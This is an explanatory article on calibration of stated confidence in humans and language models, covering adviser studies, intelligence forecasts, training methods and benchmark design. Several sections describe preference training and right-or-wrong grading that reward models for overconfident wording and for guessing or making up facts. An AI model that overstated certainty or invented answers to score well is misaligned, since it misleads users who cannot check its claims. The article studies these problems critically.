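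Reasons can be useful for calibration even if they don't explain the model's answer, as long as they make its confidence follow its accuracy more closely. To test this, a researcher could replace a model's objections with objections of similar length written for another question. If confidence fell just as much, the content of the objections would not matter, and the prompt would only be lowering confidence. Koriat and colleagues' subjects might have failed a similar test, since the strength of their objections had almost no relation to their confidence.

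## Pressure to sound certain and the honest expression of doubt

People who expect to discuss their answers with peers state less confidence, but they may not feel any less sure. The confidence people state depends partly on who is listening, and a listener can be misled in three ways. Suppose an adviser's answers to a certain kind of question are right 60% of the time, but the listener ends up 90% sure of them. The adviser may feel 90% sure and say so, misjudging their own uncertainty. They may feel 60% sure but say 90% because it sounds better. Or they may feel 60% sure and say there is "a good chance", which the listener takes to mean 90%.

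Feedback and practice mainly address the first failure. The second depends on what speakers gain by sounding sure, and the third on the words they choose.

### What listeners reward

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, whom they thought more knowledgeable. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic.

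Advisers seem to respond to this preference. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had people try to sell their advice to others. The sellers were overconfident, which helped them sell, and competing with other sellers made them even more overconfident.

The advantage of overconfidence depends on whether listeners find out who was right. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 377 people to guess strangers' weights from five photographs, with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either very confident (about 95%) or unsure (about 30%), and either always right or always wrong.

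When people got no feedback, they moved 93% of the way from their own guess to a confident adviser's, and 60% of the way to an unsure one's. Whether the adviser was right made no difference. When people learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, the adviser's accuracy affected how far they moved, and confidence had no significant effect. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong (2.4 out of 5, against 3.0 for advisers who were unsure and wrong).

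A third group could pay to learn how accurate the adviser had been. People with a confident adviser paid 0.6 times out of five on average, compared with 1.6 times for people with an unsure adviser. Confidence persuaded people and made them less likely to check. This is a problem for users of language models, who often ask about things they can't easily check. Steyvers and Peters add that people who know little about a subject are worse at judging how much someone else knows about it.

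Each adviser in the experiment was equally confident about every photograph, so it didn't test how people respond to good calibration. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025), advisers whose confidence varied more from one prediction to the next seemed more expert, even when their average confidence was lower. The study also found that people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking tended to see very high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify it.

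How an adviser expresses doubt also matters. Gaertig and Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 people for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advisers who gave a range, a numerical probability, or said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, however, people disliked hearing "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

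In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added ranges to advisers' numerical forecasts. In all but one of the studies where people chose between the adviser's forecast and their own, adding a range made them at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's. These results are hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's, but they suggest that an adviser can be precise about uncertainty without losing influence.

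### Analysts who have to defend their forecasts

Managers question intelligence analysts' forecasts before officials read them, and a confident mistake can damage an analyst's career. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government unit made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability from 0/10 to 10/10.

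The forecasts were very good, with an AUROC of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.074, but they were underconfident by 7.6 points. Underconfidence was greater for forecasts that mattered more to policy (a median of 7.1 points, against 4.4 for the others). It was also greater for hard forecasts than for easy ones (10.6 against 4.4), the opposite of the usual hard-easy effect.

Mandel and Barnes think that analysts are cautious because they are accountable to several sceptical audiences. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not measure accountability or compare the analysts with less accountable forecasters. The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they were not simply avoiding commitment.

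Kelly and Mandel's training study partly tested this explanation, because nobody would blame the analysts for mistakes in it. The analysts were still underconfident on the two-choice questions, which suggests that their caution had become a habit or had little to do with blame.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) translated 2,013 forecasts by intelligence analysts from words such as "likely" into numbers. These forecasts were also well calibrated on the whole, distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't, and were underconfident. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling such analysts to beware of overconfidence will mostly make them more underconfident and their reports less informative.

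Mandel and Barnes also corrected the 1,514 forecasts by raising their odds to the power 2.2, which is temperature scaling with a temperature of about 0.45. This turns a forecast of 75% into 92%. The correction reduced the typical gap between forecast and outcome from 12.7 points to 4.2, but they tested it on the same forecasts they had used to fit it.

They point out two difficulties with such a correction. Officials who have learned that the analysts are timid may already read "75%" as 90%, and would then adjust forecasts that had already been corrected. It is also unclear whether the corrected number is still anyone's belief.

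### What "likely" means to a reader

The Canadian unit removed the numbers before publishing its reports, so officials saw only the words. About 16% of its forecasts never had numbers, because the analysts considered words such as "could" and "might" too vague to convert to numbers.

In 1961, American military planners gave the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success, but their written advice to President Kennedy said only that it had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the advice, later said they had expected readers to understand this as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

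People who agree on a phrase can mean different things by it. Sherman Kent, who led the American office that wrote national intelligence estimates, asked his colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in an estimate they had approved together. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood probability words in sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel officially defines these words. "Very likely", for instance, means a chance of at least 90%. People generally understood the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their interpretations closer to the definitions.

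Steyvers and Peters report that recent language models translate between probability words and numbers much as people do on average. But individual readings can differ widely from the average. If half of a model's users read "likely" as 60% and the other half as 90%, the average reading is 75%. A statement that the model calls "likely" and that has a 75% chance of being true would then look perfectly calibrated, although every user would misjudge its probability by 15 percentage points.

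### How preference training can favour confident wording

Developers often train chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. That score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the people comparing answers prefer confident wording, the training rewards the chat model for using it.

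Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose that two versions of an answer differ only in that one includes a doubt, and people choose the version without it 60% of the time. In the usual mathematical model of preferences, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

score gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Developers usually add a penalty, with a strength β, for moving away from the original model. With this penalty, the best policy is to change the odds of using the confident version as follows:

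new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

If β is 0.1, the odds of leaving out the doubt rise by a factor of about 58. A model that used to include the doubt half the time would now do so less than 2% of the time, even though 40% of the choices favoured including it. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this bias by attaching confidence scores to answers. The models tended to prefer answers with high stated confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. One of their remedies is to train the reward model on examples where high confidence earns a better score only when it accompanies the better answer.

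Steyvers and Peters likewise suggest that models may tend not to express uncertainty because the people whose preferences shape them are biased against it. Gaertig and Simmons' studies suggest that how doubt is expressed may matter here too. People comparing answers might mark down "I'm not sure" but accept "about 70%". If so, models could learn to express doubt in numbers without being rated much lower.

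Preference training is only one possible cause of overconfidence, since rewarding only correct answers also leaves a model free to claim certainty.

### Faithful confidence

Faithful confidence matches a model's own internal uncertainty rather than its accuracy. Researchers usually use self-consistency as the measure of that uncertainty.

Matching a model's stated confidence to how consistently it answers can conflict with calibration. Suppose a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten to each of a hundred questions, and 60 of those answers are right. If it states 90% confidence, it is faithful to its consistency but overconfident by 30 points. If it states 60%, it is calibrated but seems much less settled on its answers than it is. Stating 75% misses both targets by 15 points. To meet both, the model would have to report two numbers, one for its consistency and one for its chance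 of being right.

Agreement is also only one measure of internal uncertainty, and it doesn't always match a model's ratings of its own answers. If the model in this example, when asked, gave its usual answer a 60% chance of being true, stating 60% would be both calibrated and faithful to that judgment. So part of the conflict comes from treating agreement as what the model "really" believes.

### Training with metacognitive feedback

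*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* trains models to express confidence faithfully. The model writes its confidence beside each sentence of its response, and that confidence should match how consistently the model's other responses support the sentence. The reward depends mainly on this match, but also on accuracy, calibration and format.

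The new element is a second question. The model also predicts what share of its confidences were faithful, and the researchers compare this prediction, P, with the actual share, A:

Z = 1 − (P − A)²

If a response is more faithful than average for its question, training multiplies its faithfulness signal by 1 + Z, where Z is larger when the model more accurately predicts the share of its confidences that are faithful. Suppose four of a response's five confidences were faithful. The multiplier is 2 if the model predicted 80%, and 1.75 if it predicted 30%. Responses less faithful than average get no multiplier.

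The researchers trained each model on 2,000 trivia questions and tested it on ten datasets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score here compares the model's internal confidence with its accuracy.

| | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
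| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Both models reached at least 0.81 on every dataset, including mathematics. This is better transfer than most calibration training achieves, probably because faithful confidence doesn't require lowering confidence by different amounts in different subjects.

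The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is large for Qwen3, but it may not come from the self-predictions. Even a prediction that is wrong by 30 points gives a multiplier of 1.91, so the method nearly doubles the weight of faithfulness in almost every above-average response. The comparison in the table removes the multiplier altogether, so it can't separate the effect of this extra weight from the effect of accurate self-predictions.

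The Llama results also show that faithfully reported confidence can still be inaccurate. Metacognitive feedback made Llama's stated confidence more faithful than ordinary training did, but its Brier score was worse. Always stating 41%, Llama's average accuracy, would have scored about 0.24, slightly better than its internal confidence, so even a perfectly faithful report of that confidence would have scored worse than the average alone.

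The researchers then had another model replace the numbers with suitable phrases, which left faithfulness almost unchanged (0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3). Human judges preferred the results to those of an earlier fine-tuning method in at least 95% of comparisons, on naturalness, helpfulness and two other qualities.

They also tested larger commercial models with a prompt designed to make them express doubt faithfully. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. Newer models have since replaced both, and neither was trained for this test, so the comparison mainly shows what a small model can gain from such training.

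### Choosing words for a listener

Developers can also train a model on whether listeners accept its answers. In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had one model answer trivia questions while a second model, acting as the listener, accepted or rejected each answer based on how confident it sounded. The training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. When people acted as the listeners, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the same model before training, and about as many right ones.

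This approach directly addresses the third failure, because the speaker gains nothing from a phrase that the listener misreads. But the listener only accepts or rejects each answer, so the speaker learns to sound trustworthy or doubtful and has little reason to distinguish a 65% chance from a 95% one.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a model's answers without changing the model. The method first estimates a confidence for each answer, either from its wording or from the model's internal signals, and corrects it using a curve fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. It then looks up phrases that readers understand as roughly the corrected confidence, and a language model works them into the answer.

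To build the list of phrases, the researchers inserted each phrase into statements that nobody could check and had three small language models rate how confident the results sounded. They recorded the spread of the ratings as well as the average, to distinguish a phrase always rated 70% from one sometimes rated 50% and sometimes 90%.

Across five models, the method worked best when the original confidence came from agreement between 20 repeated answers. The table shows how much it reduced the wording's expected calibration error (ECE), depending on which questions the researchers used to fit the correction.

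| Correction fitted on | Academic questions | Reading comprehension | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| Reading comprehension | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| Common misconceptions | 62% | 57% | 45% |

The correction helped on every combination, and in two cases a correction from another subject worked better than the subject's own. Yeh and colleagues explain that this can happen when the errors in both subjects have the same direction but are more consistent in one. So the transfer seems to depend on a confidence shift that happens to suit both subjects. Just telling the models to hedge produced worse calibration than the full method and preserved less of the original content.

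Yeh and colleagues also report large gains in "faithfulness", but they use the word to mean how little readers would be surprised to learn whether the answer was right, with a larger penalty for surprise when the readers agree closely. This measure does not take the model's internal uncertainty into account.

The measure is also not a proper scoring rule. If readers agree closely that an answer has a chance m of being right, the penalty is approximately (1 − m)/(2m) when it is right and m/(2(1 − m)) when it is wrong. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.50 if readers take the wording to mean 80%, but 0.40 if they take it to mean 67%. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from understating confidence. The rewriting doesn't use this measure, and the ECE results don't depend on it.

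A greater uncertainty is whether real readers would agree with the simulated ones. Yeh and colleagues checked their three models against human ratings, but Steyvers and Peters note that language models tend to confuse a speaker's belief with their own. A model might rate "It's probably Canberra" as more confident than "It's probably Sydney" because Canberra is the capital of Australia, though the speaker sounds equally sure in both. The list of phrases avoids this problem because its statements can't be checked, but the problem could affect ratings of the test answers, which can be.

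### Which target deserves the name "honest"

The case for faithful confidence starts from the ordinary meaning of honesty. Someone who repeats a false statement they sincerely believe is mistaken, but not lying. Likewise, a model that is consistent in its answer and says so is honest even if the answer is wrong. A calibrated number can also conceal how consistent a model's answers are. Like the doctor with the newborns, a model that states 60% for every answer may be perfectly calibrated, but the number doesn't show which answers it would give every time and which it would change on the next attempt.

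Mandel and Barnes' question about corrected forecasts also applies to language models. When an editor changes an analyst's 75% to 92%, the reader gets a more useful number, but one the analyst never believed. Similarly, when a program rewrites a model's answers, the new answers may be well calibrated without the model having expressed anything about its own uncertainty.

On the other hand, people ask for a probability because they want to know how far to rely on an answer. A user who is told 90% and finds that such answers are right 60% of the time will feel misled, even if the model was very consistent. It also seems less than candid for a model to keep stating 90% after learning this, because someone who took that record seriously would no longer be 90% sure. A model that has learned its own record may have to be calibrated to be faithful to everything it has learned.

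*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback* bases the choice between calibrated and faithful confidence on the application. A patient deciding whether to take a drug needs calibrated confidence. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is making up a citation may learn more from faithful confidence, because a model that is inventing details will often invent different ones when asked again. Faithful confidence can also be trained without marked answers, so it can be used in subjects where nobody has checked the model's record.

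Where there is a record of how often similar answers were right, a model could report both its consistency and that accuracy in one sentence: "I give this answer nine times out of ten, but answers like this are right about 60% of the time."

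## Designing tests of a model's calibration

The same model can look overconfident, underconfident or unbiased, depending on which questions a tester picks. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and always states 80% confidence in them, but gets 50% of hard questions right and always states 60%. Its confidence differs by 20 points between easy and hard questions and its accuracy by 40, so its sensitivity ratio, the measure of responsiveness to difficulty used earlier for people, is 0.5.

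| Questions in the test | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half easy, half hard | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.74 |
| 80% hard | 58% | 64% | +6 | 0.10 | 0.228 | 0.63 |
| 80% easy | 82% | 76% | −6 | 0.10 | 0.132 | 0.72 |

The model is the same in every row. A developer who saw only the second row might train the model to lower its confidence, which would make it even more underconfident on easy questions. ECE stays at 0.10 only because the model never states the same confidence for an easy question and a hard one.

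Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that they could not call one group of people better calibrated than another without considering how hard the test was. An overall calibration score is still useful if the test has the same mix of questions that the model's users will ask, but a developer rarely knows that mix in advance.

### Six rules from the human research

The studies of people suggest six rules for testing a model:

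- Vary the difficulty, and report easy and hard questions separately. This would detect confidence that barely responds to difficulty, which an average can hide. The tester should sort the questions without using the model's own results, for example by how often other models get them right, because luck in the model's own results would exaggerate the hard-easy effect.
- Include tasks on which the model is underconfident. This would detect a general lowering of confidence, like the one Kelly and Mandel found in intelligence analysts who had opposite biases on two tasks.
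- Report calibration and discrimination separately. This would detect a model that gives nearly every answer the same confidence, as well as one that ranks its answers well but uses the wrong numbers. Researchers use the word "calibration" for both qualities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for instance, uses it for how well confidence ranks a model's answers.
- Ask for confidence in more than one way, such as a percentage, a phrase and a choice between two questions. This would detect a habit that the model has learned for one format. GPT-4.1-mini's training in stating percentages did not help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right.
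- Hold out whole subjects, so that the model trains on none of their questions. This would detect a correction that suits only the training subjects.
- Retest after every update. This would detect confidence that has not kept up with changes in the model's knowledge, especially on contrast sets, which contain questions that only one of two versions gets right.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, show why the fifth rule matters. They studied language models acting as judges, which state how likely another model's answer is to be correct. They fitted corrections to the judges' confidence on one kind of task, such as school mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarizing. These corrections did harm in 34% of cases. Fitting a temperature to 16 marked answers from the new task instead did harm in 9%.

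Afrin and Shihab prove that checking whether accuracy is similar in the old and new subjects cannot replace this work. Suppose a judge gives 100% to half the answers and 0% to the rest. In one subject, every answer given 100% is right and every answer given 0% is wrong. In another, half the answers in each group are right. Accuracy is 50% in both subjects, but the judge's confidence is perfect in the first and useless in the second. They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new subject without either marked answers from it or some assumption about how it resembles the old one.

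### Two weaknesses of ECE

Like the doctor with the newborns, a model can get a perfect ECE by always stating its average accuracy. In the example above, a model that stated 70% for everything would have an ECE of 0 on the even mix, but its Brier score would be worse than the original model's (0.210 against 0.180). Its ECE would also rise to 0.12 on both of the other tests, where the mix is different. Afrin and Shihab use the Brier score and a logarithmic score as their main measures partly for this reason.

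ECE also depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between bins. Suppose a model states 81% confidence on one set of questions and gets 95% right, then states 89% on an equally large set and gets 75% right. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is 0. If the tester splits the bin at 85%, confidence and accuracy differ by 14 points in each half, and ECE is 0.14. A smoothed version of ECE avoids sharp boundaries by averaging over nearby confidences.

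If a model states the same confidence for easy and hard questions, its answers to both fall in the same bin, however the bins are drawn. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's probability experts were right 59% of the time when they said 50% on easy questions, though 50% should mean a pure guess. Only a separate score for easy questions can reveal this kind of error.

### How many answers each bin needs

The share of right answers in a small bin can be far from the model's real accuracy by luck. If a bin holds n answers, each with a chance p of being right, the 95% margin of error is about:

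1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 25 answers at 80% accuracy, the margin is 16 points, which is larger than most gaps a tester would look for. The table shows roughly how many answers a bin needs for smaller margins.

| Accuracy in the bin | Answers for a margin of 5 points | Answers for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 380 | 2,400 |
| 80% | 250 | 1,500 |
| 90% | 140 | 860 |

A test with ten equally full confidence bins needs a few thousand answers to measure accuracy in each bin to within 5 percentage points, and more if most of the model's answers fall in two or three bins. Reporting results separately for easy and hard questions doubles the number of answers needed. Asking the same questions again doesn't help much, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

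Small samples also push ECE upwards. Even a perfectly calibrated model will have a small gap in each bin by chance, and ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, so they can't cancel. With 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 answers, it produces about 0.02. A tester can estimate this figure for any test by simulating right and wrong answers using the model's stated probabilities. Comparing ECE between a small test and a large one is unfair unless the tester adjusts for this figure.

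### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all older than the leading models of late 2026. They wrote 200 four-choice questions and kept them private so that models could not train on them. There are 50 questions in each of four categories: physical scenes, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times, with a probability from 0 to 100.

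One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question. The last two columns below compare each Brier score with the score that the same test-taker would get by always stating their average accuracy as their confidence. Subtracting the Brier score from this second score gives the discrimination term minus the calibration term in Murphy's decomposition.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating average accuracy | Improvement |
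|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank the models' calibration by Brier score, but this score also rewards knowledge. The top three scores are almost identical, yet they have different causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well largely because it knew more of the answers, while the volunteer knew less but judged their own answers better. Flash-Lite would have done much better by stating 55% every time.

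Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. But the test can't distinguish between the best models. The ECEs of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Standard are about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance if its answers were spread evenly over the bins. The three runs show how much a model varies from one attempt to the next, but not how much its score would change with a different set of 200 questions.

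ConfidenceBench follows some of the six rules. It reports each category separately and includes one, the "unknowable" questions, on which good models are underconfident. They stated about 25% confidence but guessed right far more often than that, apparently because some of these facts are easier to guess than the category's name suggests. A model trained only to lower its confidence would do worse on this category.

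Every question uses the same prompt, so the stated numbers may partly reflect the prompt's wording or how well the model follows instructions, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge. Refusals also complicate the scores. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, and most refusals across the models were on the questions about books, usually because of copyright. The researchers counted each refusal as a random guess at 25%, so a model's copyright policy affects its calibration score. Leaving refusals out would have favoured models that refuse hard questions.

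### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks don't require a probability. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to make things up, just as exams scored this way encourage students to guess. A correctness-only reward in training creates the same incentive.

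If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it doesn't know and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on any benchmark that scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine did this. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but its rubric may still give more to an answer containing invented facts. They argue that adding a few tests for invented facts would not change much as long as the benchmarks developers care most about reward guessing.

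The argument proves that the grading rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers pursuing benchmark scores and how much comes from the rewards used in training.

Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold, t, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is:

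p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t, because the expected score is otherwise zero or negative.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 60% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
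| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3. They want the threshold written into the instructions because otherwise a model has to guess how cautious to be. A cautious model would then beat a bold one on tests with harsh penalties and lose to it on tests with mild ones, even if their confidence estimates were equally accurate.

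A model has "behavioral calibration" if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. A tester can check this by giving the model the same questions at several thresholds. The model should be right between 50% and 75% of the time on the questions it answers at a threshold of 50% but declines at 75%. If it answers the same questions at every threshold, it isn't using its confidence to decide whether to answer.

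Testing a model at many confidence thresholds is close to asking it for a probability. If each score is multiplied by 1 − t, where t is the threshold, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is q − q²/2 if its answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. This is half of the RLCR reward, which combines correctness with a Brier penalty.

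A high threshold doesn't suit every task. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent tester of AI models, points out that a coding attempt that might fail can still be useful, but a model should never invent a fact. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works.

### Rates of wrong answers

Artificial Analysis runs a widely reported test of whether models abstain when they should. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and say that abstaining is better than being wrong. The firm's "hallucination rate" is:

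wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. Rates for leading models in autumn 2026 differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

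These figures show how often a model guesses instead of abstaining. They do not measure calibration, because the test never asks how confident the model is. Consider three imaginary models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 75% |
| Model B | 20 | 8 | 72 | 10% | 71% |
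| Model C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% |

Model B has a much lower rate than model A, but its answers are slightly less reliable. Model C has the worst possible rate, yet it could be perfectly calibrated if it gave each answer an accurate probability. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. On one list from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, which got 67% of the questions right.

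*KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, shows the effect of abstaining in two older models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama declined more questions and gave false answers to 30% of all questions, compared with 59% for Gemma.

A model's measured hallucination rate also depends heavily on how the test defines hallucination and which questions it includes. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A drop that large between versions is a good reason to retest after every update.

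The firm has begun to address Kalai and colleagues' complaint. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the overall index and a low hallucination rate makes up another 5%, so abstaining now earns some credit. But the confidence a model needs before answering is worthwhile is unstated and differs between models. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50%, answering one more question raises its expected index only if its chance of being right is above about 77%. For a model with the same hallucination rate that gets 30% right, the threshold is about 53%. A stated threshold would be the same for both models, and asking for a probability with each answer would let the firm measure calibration as well.
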